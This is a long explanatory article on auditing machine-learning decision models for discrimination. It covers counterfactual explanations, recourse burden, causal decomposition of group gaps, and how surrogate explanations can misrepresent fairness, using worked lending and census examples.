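If distance is the sum of the absolute changes in standardised units, the closest counterfactual changes late payments, not income. If it is the sum of the squared changes, the closest counterfactual changes all three inputs (by +0.10, +0.07 and −0.14). Wachter and colleagues suggest summing the absolute changes, each divided by a measure of how much that input varies between people, partly because this tends to change only a few inputs. The lender's explanation about income is the closest counterfactual only if the search can't change the other inputs. That restriction may be reasonable, since nobody can undo a late payment.

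A small change to a person's data is useless as an explanation if it describes an impossible person. Wachter and colleagues trained a neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. The data coded race as 0 or 1, but when the search for small changes used a crude distance measure, it produced fractional and negative values for race. When the researchers forced race to be 0 or 1, the search gave grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. Scaling each input by its spread returned the averages to a realistic range.

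*Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (Cavus and Yardimci, 2026) measures several properties of a counterfactual. Validity is whether the model would approve the altered applicant. Proximity is the size of the change, and sparsity is the number of inputs that change. Plausibility is how close the altered applicant is to a real person in the data.

Applicants need plausible explanations, but requiring plausibility can hide discrimination from an auditor. In *PreCoF*, Goethals, Martens and Calders (2023) imagine hiring data in which all the men are tall and all the women are short. A search limited to plausible people will never find that a rejected woman would have got the job if she were taller, because the data contain no tall women. Auditors need that explanation, so Goethals and colleagues ignore both whether an explanation is plausible and whether the person could act on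 it.

### Pooling explanations with PreCoF

PreCoF (Predictive Counterfactual Fairness) uses explanations of single decisions as evidence about groups. It has one test for models that use the protected attribute and another for models that don't.

If a model uses the protected attribute, the auditor changes only that attribute for everyone with an unfavourable prediction, runs the model again and counts how many predictions improve in each group.

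For a model that doesn't use it, she changes the other inputs one at a time. She tries a fixed list of values for each: the nine or so values that divide a numerical input into tenths, or up to ten common values of a category. For input j and group G,

CoF(j, G) = share of G's refused members whom the model would accept if only j changed

PreCoF(j) = CoF(j, protected group) − CoF(j, other group)

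The input with the highest PreCoF is the first one to question.

Goethals and colleagues illustrate this with five girls and five boys. A model predicts failure for any pupil who attends School 2 or has a low IQ, which applies to four of the girls and three of the boys. Changing the school alone would reverse the prediction for all four girls but only one of the three boys, so the PreCoF for school is 100% − 33% = 67 points. Raising IQ alone would reverse it for none of the girls and one of the boys, so the PreCoF for IQ is −33 points.

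The pupils' hobbies are even more closely tied to sex, since no boy shares a hobby with a girl. The model doesn't use hobbies, so their PreCoF is zero. But if an auditor treated hobby as an explanatory attribute and split the gap as in the university admissions example, hobby would account for all of it.

The researchers then applied both tests to random forests, models that combine many decision trees, trained on five real datasets:

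| Prediction | Predictions that improve when only the protected attribute changes | Input with the highest PreCoF after removing the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 13 women, 1 man | Marital status |
| Reoffending by young people in Catalonia | 7 foreigners, no locals | National group |
| Violent crime in US communities | None | Share of children whose parents never married |
| Above-average grade in Portuguese | 3 boys, no girls | School |
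| Passing the US bar exam | 45 non-white students, 3 white students | Law school admission test score |

The seven foreigners make up a quarter of the 28 people the model predicted would reoffend. Because the group is so small, the 95% confidence interval for that share is wide, from about 11% to 45%. Goethals and colleagues left out a well-known German credit dataset because it contained too few people in each group who were refused credit.

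National group is an obvious proxy for being foreign. Removing national group and foreign status cut the gap in favourable predictions from 17.5 points to about 1 and lowered accuracy by only about a percentage point. Admission test scores are harder to judge, because they may measure something that matters for the bar exam.

The two tests give opposite results on the Portuguese data. When sex was an input, being male counted against three boys. But girls more often attended the school with lower average grades, so the model without sex as an input put them at a disadvantage even though they had better grades than boys on average. Removing sex widened the gap in boys' favour from 4.3 points to 11.5. An auditor who ran only the first test would have missed the disadvantage to girls and worried about boys instead.

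PreCoF also depends on the cut-off, because it records changes in decisions, not scores. In another experiment, the researchers randomly assigned a sex to each bank customer and added an input that was related to both sex and the outcome. The input strongly affected a decision tree's scores but never moved anyone across the cut-off of 0.5. A comparison of average SHAP values between the sexes ranked this input first, while PreCoF did not flag it until the cut-off was 0.7 or 0.8. If a lender often moves its cut-off, the auditor should use both methods.

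A more serious weakness is that PreCoF changes only one input at a time, so it misses people who are far from approval. In the bar exam data, changing almost any single input reversed the rejection for a larger share of white students than of non-white students, because the non-white students the model rejected were further below the cut-off and needed more than one change.

### How much each group has to change

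Other methods measure that distance directly. Researchers call the changes that would win someone approval recourse, and a group's average cost of recourse its burden:

burden(G) = average distance between G's refused members and their counterfactuals

*CERTIFAI* (2019) calculated the burden by race for a model trained on the census income data and found that it was higher for Black people and those recorded as "Other" than for the remaining groups.

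Outliers can make an average misleading. In an example adapted from *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups* (Kavouras, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2023), a lender refuses five people in each group. The cost is the extra income each person would need to be approved, in thousands of dollars.

| | Cost for each person | Burden | Share who need 2 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 | 2.0 | 60% |
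| Group B | 1, 1, 1, 2, 6 | 2.2 | 80% |

Group B has the higher burden, but only because one person in it needs 6,000 dollars more income. If nobody can realistically raise their income by more than 2,000 dollars, group A is worse off. An auditor should publish the whole distribution of costs for each group, and Kavouras and colleagues also recommend comparing these distributions.

Another flaw of burden is that it covers only the people the lender refuses. Suppose the lender now approves the three people in group B who need 1. Nobody is worse off, yet the group's burden rises from 2.2 to 4, because the two people still refused need 2 and 6. A change in burden is therefore not a reliable sign of whether a group is better or worse off.

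Fragkathoulas and colleagues describe a version that avoids this problem. It adds up the distances only for refused people who would have repaid, then divides the total by the number of people in the group who would repay and by the number of inputs. If group B has ten people who would repay, including all five whom the lender refused, then approving the three lowers the figure from 11 ÷ 10 = 1.1 to 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8, before dividing by the number of inputs. But this version requires the auditor to know which refused applicants would have repaid, and she usually doesn't.

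All these figures also need a price for each change. It is hard to say whether two more years in a job cost a person more or less than a 10% pay rise, and the answer may differ between groups. Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues (2024), in *FACEGroup*, build limits on what people can feasibly change into the search. Kavouras and colleagues offer measures that need no prices at all. Their method, FACTS, works as follows:

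1. Find subgroups that are common among both refused women and refused men, such as married clerks who work full time.
2. List changes that would give them characteristics common among approved people.
3. Apply each change to all the women and men in the subgroup, and compare the shares who would then be approved.

On the census income data, moving to an executive job with overtime would have changed the prediction to high income for 72% of the men in that subgroup of clerks. No change on the list would have done so for as many as 70% of the women. PreCoF could not have found this difference, because the move changes two inputs at once.

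FACTS ranks subgroups by unfairness, but the rankings vary greatly between its measures. On one measure, never-married white people aged 41 to 50 who live outside a family ranked first for bias against men. Marriage would have changed the prediction for 70.5% of the women in this subgroup, just above the 70% threshold, while no change reached the threshold for the men. On the simpler measure of how many people could gain a favourable prediction at all, the difference between men and women was 11 points and the subgroup ranked 2,950th. An auditor who searches many subgroups should check the top-ranked ones on fresh data.

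### Equal approval rates and unequal costs

A lender can approve two groups at the same rate even though refused applicants in one group would have to change much more to be approved than those in the other. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports that such differences can arise without any intent to discriminate, and even in a model that passes a causal test of fairness.

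Cavus and Yardimci tested whether making predictions fairer also evens out how much applicants from different groups must change to be approved. They generated 3,357 explanations using five datasets on credit and income, three kinds of model and three ways of searching for counterfactuals. Reweighting the training data brought approval rates closer together in several datasets, but the average gap in distance between groups, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.008 to 0.012. Cavus and Yardimci suspect that the reweighted models require disadvantaged applicants to reach less populated parts of the data. Some of the rise could also come from approving the applicants who were nearest to approval, as in the example of group B.

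The search method affected the measured gaps more than the kind of model did. Searching for the most similar person whom the model approves produced significantly larger gaps against the disadvantaged group. An evolutionary search, which creates altered applicants and repeatedly improves the best ones, produced gaps close to zero. When a group has few approved members in the data, there may be no similar approved person to find, so part of a measured gap can come from the search rather than the lender.

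The sizes of these gaps are uncertain. Cavus and Yardimci sampled at most 50 refused people per group for each test, and only 14 in one group of the German data. They also counted any gap that favoured the disadvantaged group as zero, so random errors could raise the average gap instead of cancelling out.

An auditor should therefore run her own search for counterfactuals, preferably two different ones. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) develops a method that generates counterfactuals that are fair across groups. This could help applicants, but if a lender used it, an auditor could not tell from the lender's explanations whether the model itself has stricter requirements for one group.

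### Can explanation tools find individual biased predictions?

Explanation tools can reveal a pattern across a dataset without identifying the people it affects. Ruggeri, Dethise and Canini (2023), in *On Detecting Biased Predictions with Post-hoc Explanation Methods*, tested three tools on neural networks trained on the census income and German credit data. SHAP and LIME give every input a weight, which LIME calculates by fitting a simple surrogate model around each prediction. Anchors picks out the inputs that matter most for a prediction.

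The researchers used two definitions of a biased prediction. Under the first, a prediction is biased if it changes when the person's sex is changed in the data (along with "wife" or "husband", where included). Under the second, it is biased if people who are otherwise similar get a different prediction.

Across the whole census dataset, LIME's weights for sex always shifted predictions towards high income for men and towards low income for women. SHAP's weights shifted predictions only towards high income for men, but in both directions for women. The researchers took this as a sign that the model favoured men but did not penalise women.

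The tools were much worse at detecting discrimination against individuals. Changing a person's sex altered 386 of the 8,257 predictions in the census test set and 28 of the 200 in the German one. LIME and Anchors could not identify any of these cases, but SHAP's weights distinguished some of them from the rest. In the census data, these cases had an unusually large weight on weekly working hours, which few auditors would think to look for. None of the three tools could identify the cases in which similar people got different predictions.

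That last result is weaker than it looks because Ruggeri and colleagues defined most of their groups of similar people by LIME's own weights, so LIME was unlikely to distinguish group members. They also do not report what share of the 386 cases SHAP would detect, or how many false alarms it would produce.

Their most striking result came from a model trained on census data adjusted so that men and women had high incomes equally often. This model combined accuracy and group fairness better than any other version they tried, but the number of predictions that changed with sex rose from 386 to 1,486. A model can have a smaller gap between groups while more of its individual decisions depend on sex.

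The researchers found all these cases by changing a person's sex and running the model again, without using an explanation tool. An auditor with access to the model should do the same, then use explanation tools to investigate the cases she finds.

### When one explanation is enough

A single explanation is direct evidence of discrimination if it shows that changing only the protected attribute would have changed the decision. In July 2015, the Finnish company Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a man who was buying building materials online. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* reports that the company did not look into his income. He had no record of missed payments, and the scoring system gave him points for his age, sex, native language and place of residence. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

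In a Finnish credit case, it was clear that a man's sex had affected the decision without comparing approval rates for men and women. *Algorithms in credit scoring*, from Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, says that Finland's discrimination tribunal found direct discrimination on multiple grounds and set a conditional fine of 100,000 euros. The ruling dates from March 2018, according to *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*, a notice from the European Data Protection Board. But the man could not have proved discrimination from the explanation he first received. The company told him that its decision required no justification, and then referred to a credit rating based on statistical methods. The facts emerged from an official investigation that lasted more than a year.

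Wachter and colleagues point out that the law sometimes permits the use of a protected attribute, so even direct evidence that a decision depended on one does not prove that the decision was unlawful. They also warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. In their law school example, the counterfactuals changed Black students' race to white but left white students' race unchanged. Someone who saw only the white students' explanations would have missed the model's use of race.

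Changing the attribute alone can also miss direct discrimination. Suppose our lender secretly adds 0.3 points for everyone in group A. The refused applicant from group B would then score 0.3 if he changed groups, which is below 1, so he would still be refused. But he needs 0.33 units more income to get the loan, while an otherwise identical applicant from group A needs only 0.23. *CERTIFAI* can catch this by searching for the closest counterfactual twice, once with the protected attribute fixed and once with it free to change, and checking whether approval is easier to reach when it can change.

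An explanation that mentions only a possible proxy is a reason to investigate further. If a girl learns that she would have passed had she gone to another school, that may reflect a real difference in teaching, and a boy at her school might get the same explanation. The auditor has to find out how often girls and boys get this explanation, and whether pupils from the two schools perform differently. Some proxies are less ambiguous, such as relationship status in the census income data. Many women would have got a high-income prediction if their status had been "husband", a value that only men have.

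## Separating direct, indirect and background causes of a gap

When an auditor traces most of a gap to income, she learns which input produced it but not why the groups' incomes differ. Employers may pay members of group B less for the same work, in which case belonging to group B lowers a person's income. Or group B may be concentrated in a region where the main factory closed and everyone's pay fell. Group membership doesn't lower income in that case, since a member of group A living there would be just as poor. A Shapley attribution could be identical in both cases, though they need very different remedies.

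*Explaining Algorithmic Fairness Through Fairness-Aware Causal Path Decomposition* (Pan, Cui and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example. Black and Hispanic Americans were more likely than white Americans to go to hospital with COVID-19, partly because they had worse access to care. Low income and food insecurity can both limit access, but they require different public health policies.

### Drawing a causal diagram

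A causal diagram sets out an analyst's assumptions about what affects what. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one point to another means that changing the first would change the second. A diagram of a lender's decisions might have four points: group, region, income and decision. Group has an arrow directly to the decision and another to income, which has its own arrow to the decision. Region has arrows to income and to the decision, and a link to group. That link stands for some older cause of both, such as where people's grandparents settled, because living in a region doesn't make anyone a member of a group.

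Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, use this layout to distinguish three ways a group can end up with worse decisions. The direct path is the arrow from group to decision. An indirect path passes through a mediator, which is something that group membership affects, such as income here. A spurious path passes through a background factor, such as region here, that is connected to group membership but not caused by it.

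A gap that is "spurious" in the technical sense can still harm people. In one example, a company hires only people with a high level of education, in a society where education makes people less religious. In the extreme version, it hires every non-believer and no believers. The company ignores religion when hiring, and rejected applicants would not be hired if they gave up their faith. Measures that follow only the causal arrows leading out of religion are therefore zero, even though the gap between believers and non-believers is as large as possible.

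### The causal explanation formula

The formula divides a gap by changing the circumstances of group A's members in steps:

1. Start with their real approval rate.
2. Change their group to B but leave their incomes alone. The fall in the approval rate is the direct effect.
3. Also give them the incomes they would have had as members of group B. The further fall is the indirect effect.
4. Replace them with the real members of group B, who live in different places. The remaining fall is the spurious effect.

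In symbols, let W(h) be the income a person would have had in group h, and let Y(g, W(h)) mean that the lender approves the person when their group is g and their income is W(h). Then

direct effect = P(Y(A, W(A)) | A) − P(Y(B, W(A)) | A)

indirect effect = P(Y(B, W(A)) | A) − P(Y(B, W(B)) | A)

spurious effect = P(Y(B, W(B)) | A) − P(Y(B, W(B)) | B)

The middle terms cancel when we add the three lines, which leaves the real gap, P(approved | A) − P(approved | B). (Zhang and Bareinboim measure the direct effect in the opposite direction, so their version subtracts it.)

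Nobody can observe the second and third steps. An auditor can still estimate them from ordinary records if no unrecorded factor affects income and the decision together, or links either of them to group membership. The spurious effect is then

Σ (share of A living in the region − share of B living there) × B's approval rate in the region

This calculation is the same as the one for the explained part of the university's admissions gap, but with regions instead of programmes and group B's rates as the reference. The auditor can interpret the result causally only because of the diagram.

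### A gap of 4 points

Suppose a lender's scores and its applicants' incomes follow these rules, where "A" is 1 for members of group A and "rich region" is 1 for people who live in the richer of two regions:

income = A + 0.5 × rich region + other factors

score = A + 2 × income + rich region

The other factors average zero in both groups. In group A, 75% of people live in the richer region, compared with 25% in group B. The average score is 4.5 in group A and 0.5 in group B.

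| Effect | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 |
| Indirect, through income | 1 × 2 | 2 |
| Spurious, from region | (0.75 − 0.25) × (1 + 0.5 × 2) | 1 |
| Gap | | 4 |

Multiplying each input's weight by the difference between the groups' averages would give a different split, with 2.5 points for income and 0.5 for region. The half-point difference comes from the richer region raising people's incomes, which an attribution to inputs counts under income and the causal formula counts under region. If a law stopped employers from paying the groups differently, the gap would shrink by 2 points, not 2.5.

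The effects add up this neatly only in linear models. Suppose another lender approves members of group A who have high incomes and refuses everyone else. Because of pay discrimination, 80% of group A have high incomes and 40% of group B do. The gap is 80 points. If we hold incomes at group A's level, the direct effect is all 80 points, because the lender refuses members of group B at any income. If we hold incomes at group B's level, the lender would approve 40% of group B if it treated them as members of group A, so the direct effect is 40 points and the indirect effect is 40. Both splits are correct, and the auditor should say which she used.

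Effects can also cancel each other out, just as inputs' contributions can. In one of Zhang and Bareinboim's simulations, a direct effect of about 81 points and an opposing indirect effect of about 80 points left a gap of under 1 point.

### Counterfactual fairness

The same reasoning can apply to one person. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to someone if it would have been the same had they belonged to a different group. For a member of group B, they require

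P(decision if group were A | his record) = P(decision if group were B | his record)

for every possible decision. Take an applicant to the 4-point lender who belongs to group B, lives in the poorer region and has an income of 0.3. His score is 0.6, and the lender requires 3. The test has three steps:

1. Work out his unseen circumstances from his record. Neither group nor region added to his income, so other factors account for all 0.3.
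2. Change his group to A.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on group. His income becomes 1.3 and his score becomes 1 + 2.6 = 3.6.

He would have got the loan, so the refusal is not counterfactually fair. If the auditor had changed only the group on his form and left his income at 0.3, he would have scored 1.6 and she would have found nothing wrong.

Fragkathoulas and colleagues warn that counterfactual explanations and counterfactual fairness have different purposes despite their similar names. A counterfactual explanation could show that the applicant would have got the loan with an income 1.2 higher. This is useful advice for getting a loan, but it doesn't explain why his income is low. The explanation also needs no causal diagram, while the test for counterfactual fairness needs both the diagram and the equation for income.

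Deleting the protected attribute can make a model fail the test of counterfactual fairness. Kusner and colleagues describe an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. Members of one race also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. A model that uses only the car's colour overcharges members of that race. In a linear model, adding race as an input fixes this, because the model can then use a red car as a sign of aggression only to the extent that race doesn't explain the choice of colour.

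A decision based only on things that group membership does not affect always passes. The 4-point lender could therefore pass by using only region and the "other factors" behind income, at their present weights, but it would still have the spurious gap of 1 point. If that seems wrong, Kusner and colleagues would say that the list of protected attributes is incomplete. They argue that the list should normally include the causes of anything on it, so if a person's race is protected, their mother's race should be too.

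### Dividing a gap among paths

An auditor may need more detail than the three totals give. Pan and colleagues list every path that can carry a difference between groups to the model's prediction, including spurious ones, and divide the gap among the paths with Shapley values. They open paths one at a time instead of revealing inputs. Opening a path makes the values along it depend on the person's real group rather than a randomly drawn one. For the lender with the 4-point gap, this gives 1 point for the direct path, 2 for the path through income, 0.5 for the path through region alone, and 0.5 for the path through region and then income.

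They applied the method to a model that predicts 15-year survival from American health survey data on 14,704 people. These are some of the paths from race to the prediction, in percentage points:

| Path | Contribution to white people's lead | Contribution to accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Poverty and food aid | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Poverty and food aid, then a blood test for inflammation | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Blood pressure | 1.3 | 0.1 |
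| Blood protein | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Blood cell counts | −0.8 | Almost none |

An ordinary attribution would credit the second path to the blood test, although the path starts with poverty. Pan and colleagues also use the last column to choose which paths to cut. Blood pressure adds more to the gap and less to accuracy than blood protein does, so it would be the better one to cut.

Sometimes nobody knows which of two inputs causes the other. Poverty and eligibility for food aid could be such a pair. The method merges such inputs into one, so the auditor doesn't have to guess the direction but can no longer separate their effects.

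### When a fairness correction creates a new proxy

Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, show that attempts to remove discrimination can move it to another input. Suppose loan officers set interest rates by salary and race and ignore postcodes:

interest rate = base rate − salary − race

Race is a positive number for white applicants and a negative one for others, and the wealth of an applicant's postcode has a correlation of 0.5 with it. Salary is unrelated to race. If a lender trains a model on these decisions with race deleted, and all the variables have the same spread, the model learns

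interest rate = base rate − salary − 0.5 × postcode wealth

The correction has changed the influence of postcode, an input associated with race that no loan officer ever considered. Grabowicz and colleagues call this induced discrimination.

Methods designed to satisfy fairness measures can do this too. In one simulation, the outcome depended on a single input, which was correlated with the protected attribute. A second input had no effect on the outcome. As the researchers strengthened the second input's correlation with the protected attribute, models trained to meet demographic parity or equalised odds relied on it more. The second input let the models offset the group difference in the useful input while still using the useful input. Two other methods, reweighing the data and adjusting a finished model's predictions, avoided relying on the second input by using the protected attribute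 itself.

Correcting a model to narrow a gap can change how much each input influences its decisions, and this can hurt members of the group that the correction is supposed to help. If a hiring model favours short hair because it is more common among men, an employer can narrow the gap by penalising short hair, but this also penalises women with short hair. An auditor should therefore compare each input's influence before and after a correction.

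Grabowicz and colleagues suggest training the model with race included, then averaging its predictions for each applicant over the races in the population. In the loan example, this returns the weight on postcodes to zero. But the lender has to hold data on race, and any discrimination that has already affected salaries stays in the model unless the lender corrects the salaries first.

### Where the diagram comes from

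Different causal diagrams can fit the same data. Suppose landlords in the richer region turn away members of group B. Group membership then affects region, which reverses the arrow between them. The lender's records could be the same, but its 4-point gap would now split into 1 point direct, 3 indirect and none spurious. The lender will presumably prefer the first diagram, because a gap with a background cause seems to be no one's fault.

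*Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) compares two causal diagrams for the same 299 heart failure patients. A medical expert helped draw the first, and an algorithm inferred the second from the data. The direct effect of sex on death was −6.9 points under the first diagram and +3.2 under the second. This change of sign is weak evidence that the choice of diagram matters, because the estimate from the expert's diagram had a standard deviation of more than 39 points. Stronger evidence is that every factor except one, a measure of how well the heart pumps, moved from the indirect effect to the spurious effect under the second diagram. The algorithms can't replace expertise here, since the best of the four tested found only 10 of the 27 links in the expert's diagram. But that diagram was largely one person's view, and it contained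 loops, which the method doesn't allow.

Defenders of causal methods can reply that an auditor who conditions on choice of programme also makes assumptions about what caused that choice, and a diagram at least shows those assumptions so that others can challenge them. If the auditor doesn't know which way the region arrow points, she can report a range of 2 to 3 points for the indirect effect. The direct effect is 1 point in either case. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) develops this idea for counterfactual fairness, with bounds instead of a single figure.

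Another reply is sensitivity analysis, which shows how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to overturn a result. Rajamanickam (2026), in *Decomposing Discrimination*, studied 89,465 mortgage applications in New York State, where lenders denied 17.0% of Black applicants and 9.5% of white ones. The estimated effect of race was 7.9 points, of which 6.1 ran through applicants' finances and 1.9 were direct (the parts don't quite add up because of rounding). A direct effect of that size multiplies the risk of denial by about 1.2. The standard formula for the required strength, known as the E-value, is

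E-value = risk ratio + √[ risk ratio × (risk ratio − 1) ]

which comes to about 1.7. An unrecorded factor could therefore account for the whole direct effect if it were associated with both race and denial by risk ratios of about 1.7. Inherited wealth could well be that strong. The 95% confidence interval for the direct effect starts at 0.1 points, where the E-value is only about 1.1.

The mortgage figures are more useful as an illustration than as a finding. The data contained no credit scores, so Rajamanickam inferred them from interest rates and lenders' reasons for denial. Part of the "cause" therefore comes from the decision it is supposed to explain. Rajamanickam also claims that the method works even when unrecorded factors affect both finances and denials, but the proof treats applicants with the same recorded finances as comparable, which they aren't if such factors exist.

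### Whether race or sex can be a cause

Some statisticians accept something as a cause only if an experimenter could manipulate it, which would exclude race because nobody can assign it at random. Judea Pearl, whose work underlies these diagrams, and several philosophers reply that we can reason about causes even when practical limits prevent an experiment.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) object, in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, that separating a direct effect from an indirect one requires assuming that each arrow in a causal diagram is a separate mechanism, which could be changed while the others stayed the same. In the Berkeley admissions case, an analyst has to imagine changing applicants' sex without changing which departments they choose. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. If so, sex could not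 stay the same while those supposed effects changed.

The difficulty is greatest for individuals. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) imagines a lender refusing a mortgage to Nora, a Latina applicant. To judge whether she would have got the mortgage if she were not Latina, we have to decide what else about her would be different, such as where she grew up. Different choices can give contradictory answers. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) warns that we may end up comparing two vastly different fictitious people.

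Changing only the recorded sex and running the model again avoids much of this, but it doesn't show how sex affected an applicant's income. An auditor still needs the disputed assumptions to work that out, so she should present indirect effects and verdicts on counterfactual fairness with less confidence than a direct effect she has tested on the model.

### Direct effects and direct discrimination in law

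Zhang and Bareinboim and Rajamanickam all treat the direct effect as a measure of disparate treatment, but the two can differ because a direct effect is whatever doesn't pass through a recorded mediator. If the 1 direct point at the lender with the 4-point gap reflected savings that the auditor had not recorded, adding savings to the diagram would make that point indirect. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) analyses the census income data and finds that about 16 points of a 19-point gap between men and women are direct. No single decision-maker set these incomes in the way that a lender decides on a loan, so those 16 points must combine the effects of many employers, careers and choices that the census did not record.

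Direct discrimination can also occur without a direct effect. Deliberate redlining is one example, because the protected attribute affects the decision through the postcode. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann point out that Title VII, the main US statute on job discrimination, forbids employers from letting sex be a motivating factor in a decision, even when other factors also motivated it. An employer that rejects a woman partly because of her sex may break that rule even if it would have rejected her anyway.

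Indirect effects do not match indirect discrimination either, because the law excuses some of them as business necessity. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) therefore lets the user declare which of the three effects are necessary to the business and requires the others to be zero. A spurious effect may also need a justification, since a neutral rule about region can put a group at a disadvantage whether or not group membership influences where people live. Grabowicz and colleagues warn that a permitted path needs a limit. Otherwise, a lender with a good reason to consider postcodes could give them far more weight than that reason supports.

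## When an explanation looks fair and the outcomes are not

A lender under investigation may offer to show that its model ignores sex, but such a model can still produce unequal outcomes for men and women. Begley and colleagues retrained their neural network for the census income data so that its output no longer depended on sex, and the importance of sex fell to zero. The old and new versions still made the same prediction for over 98% of the people in the test data, and the gap between men and women fell only from 19.3 to 18.4 percentage points.

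### Why the gap survives

The zero is correct, because changing the sex in a person's record does not change the retrained model's prediction. The output is therefore functionally independent of sex. Demographic parity requires statistical independence, which means that knowing people's predictions gives no clue to their sex. The retrained model did not meet that requirement because it relied more on marital status and "relationship", which carry much of the same information as sex.

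The gap can stay exactly the same. In an invented example, a lender approves anyone who scores 10 points or more, and 60% of its male applicants have "husband" in their records.

| | Old model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Points for being male | 6 | 0 |
| Points for "husband" | 10 | 20 |
| Husbands' score | 16 | 20 |
| Other men's score | 6 | 0 |
| Women's score | 0 | 0 |
| Part of the gap in average scores due to sex | 6 | 0 |
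| Part due to "husband" | 6 | 12 |
| Whole gap in average scores | 12 | 12 |

Both models approve every husband and nobody else. An auditor who checked only the contribution of sex would think the lender had removed half of the gap. If she added up all the contributions, she would get 12 points for each model, because the contributions have to sum to the whole gap.

In the census experiment, "relationship" also became more important for accuracy after the retraining. A developer who saw only that result might defend the input as useful, without noticing that the model now used it in place of sex.

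Nobody has to make a mistake for this to happen, though people can also make explanations misleading on purpose.

### Explanations that fit one group better than another

A surrogate model can imitate the original well for one group and badly for another, and its average fidelity will not show the difference. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) checked for such differences in four settings: income, law school, intensive care and reoffending. In each, they trained a neural network and a logistic regression, a simpler model that adds up weighted inputs.

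They then explained both models with LIME, SHAP and two surrogates that imitate the whole model. One surrogate is a short decision tree and the other is a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each input. Normally, neither the models nor the explanations received the protected attribute.

The table gives the results for the neural networks. Fidelity here is the share of people for whom the explanation and the model give the same prediction. Each figure is the average difference between groups, in percentage points.

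| Prediction | Groups | LIME | GAM | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 20.6 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race (five groups) | 12.2 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Reoffending | Race (two groups) | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.3 |

For the logistic regressions, which are easier to imitate, no difference exceeded 4.5 points. Averages hid the worst cases, such as one in the bar exam data, where LIME's fidelity was 21.4 points lower for one racial group than for all students together.

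The majority group can have the worse explanations. On the income data, LIME's fidelity for one sex was 6.9 points below the average and 20.6 points below its fidelity for the other. Both figures can be true only if the sex with the lower fidelity made up about two-thirds of the people, which in this dataset means men. One likely reason is that the model predicts a low income for most women, which is easy to imitate.

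SHAP's differences in fidelity were all zero, but this was guaranteed because SHAP values always add up to the model's prediction when the explanation covers every input. When Balagopalan and colleagues limited the explanation to fewer inputs, as people often do to keep it readable, differences appeared and grew.

### How a faithful-looking surrogate can hide a gap

Balagopalan and colleagues also prove how much a surrogate misstates demographic parity. Count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, and let the error be the surrogate's decision minus the model's. Then

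surrogate's gap = model's gap + (average error in group A − average error in group B)

Take the lender that approves 600 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 420 of 1,000 in group B, and suppose an analyst fits a surrogate to it:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by the model | 600 | 420 |
| Approved only by the surrogate | 20 | 80 |
| Approved only by the model | 40 | 0 |
| Approved by the surrogate | 580 | 500 |
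| Fidelity | 94% | 92% |
| Average error | −2 points | +8 points |

The surrogate's gap is 18 + (−2 − 8) = 8 points, less than half the real gap, because its errors in group B all go in the same direction. Yet its overall fidelity is 93%, and the two groups' fidelity differs by only 2 points.

The reverse can also happen. For LIME on the income data, fidelity differed by 20.6 points between the sexes, but the average errors differed by only 0.8 points. In every test, the average errors differed by less than 5 points (averaged over pairs when there were more than two groups). So these explanations would usually have misstated the overall gap only slightly, even when many people in one group got an explanation that didn't match their own prediction.

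Better training of the explanations sometimes helped. When the model was a neural network, giving more weight to the cases LIME initially got wrong reduced the differences on three of the four datasets. For the decision trees, training on equal numbers from each group mostly had little effect.

On the bar exam data, making the neural network fairer cut the difference in the decision tree's fidelity between racial groups from 7.4 points to 0.8. But how well the tree reproduced the network's ranking of students still differed between the groups by about 7 points. An auditor therefore can't assume that a fairer model's explanations are equally good for every group.

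### Equal explanations are no certificate of fairness

Explanations can also be more stable for one group than for another. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *GESD*, propose a measure of this, which works as follows:

1. Average a person's SHAP and LIME explanations.
2. Change the person's inputs slightly, or replace a few with typical values, and explain the prediction again.
3. Add up how far the inputs' weights have moved, ignoring direction. If the total is Δ, the stability score is 1 ÷ (1 + Δ).
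4. Repeat this many times, average the scores within each group and take the difference between the groups.

If the weights always move by 0.25 in group A and by 1 in group B, the stability scores are 0.8 and 0.5, and the measure is 0.3.

Their results show that stable explanations and equal outcomes need not go together. On German credit data, a model trained on reweighted data had a stability difference of only 0.01, but its rates of favourable predictions differed by 24 points between the groups. On data about pupils' maths grades, a model trained by another fairness method had a difference of 3 points in favourable predictions and one of 0.07 in stability. An auditor who looked only at the explanations would worry about the wrong model. (The stability scores come from samples of 100 people, so small differences between them mean little.)

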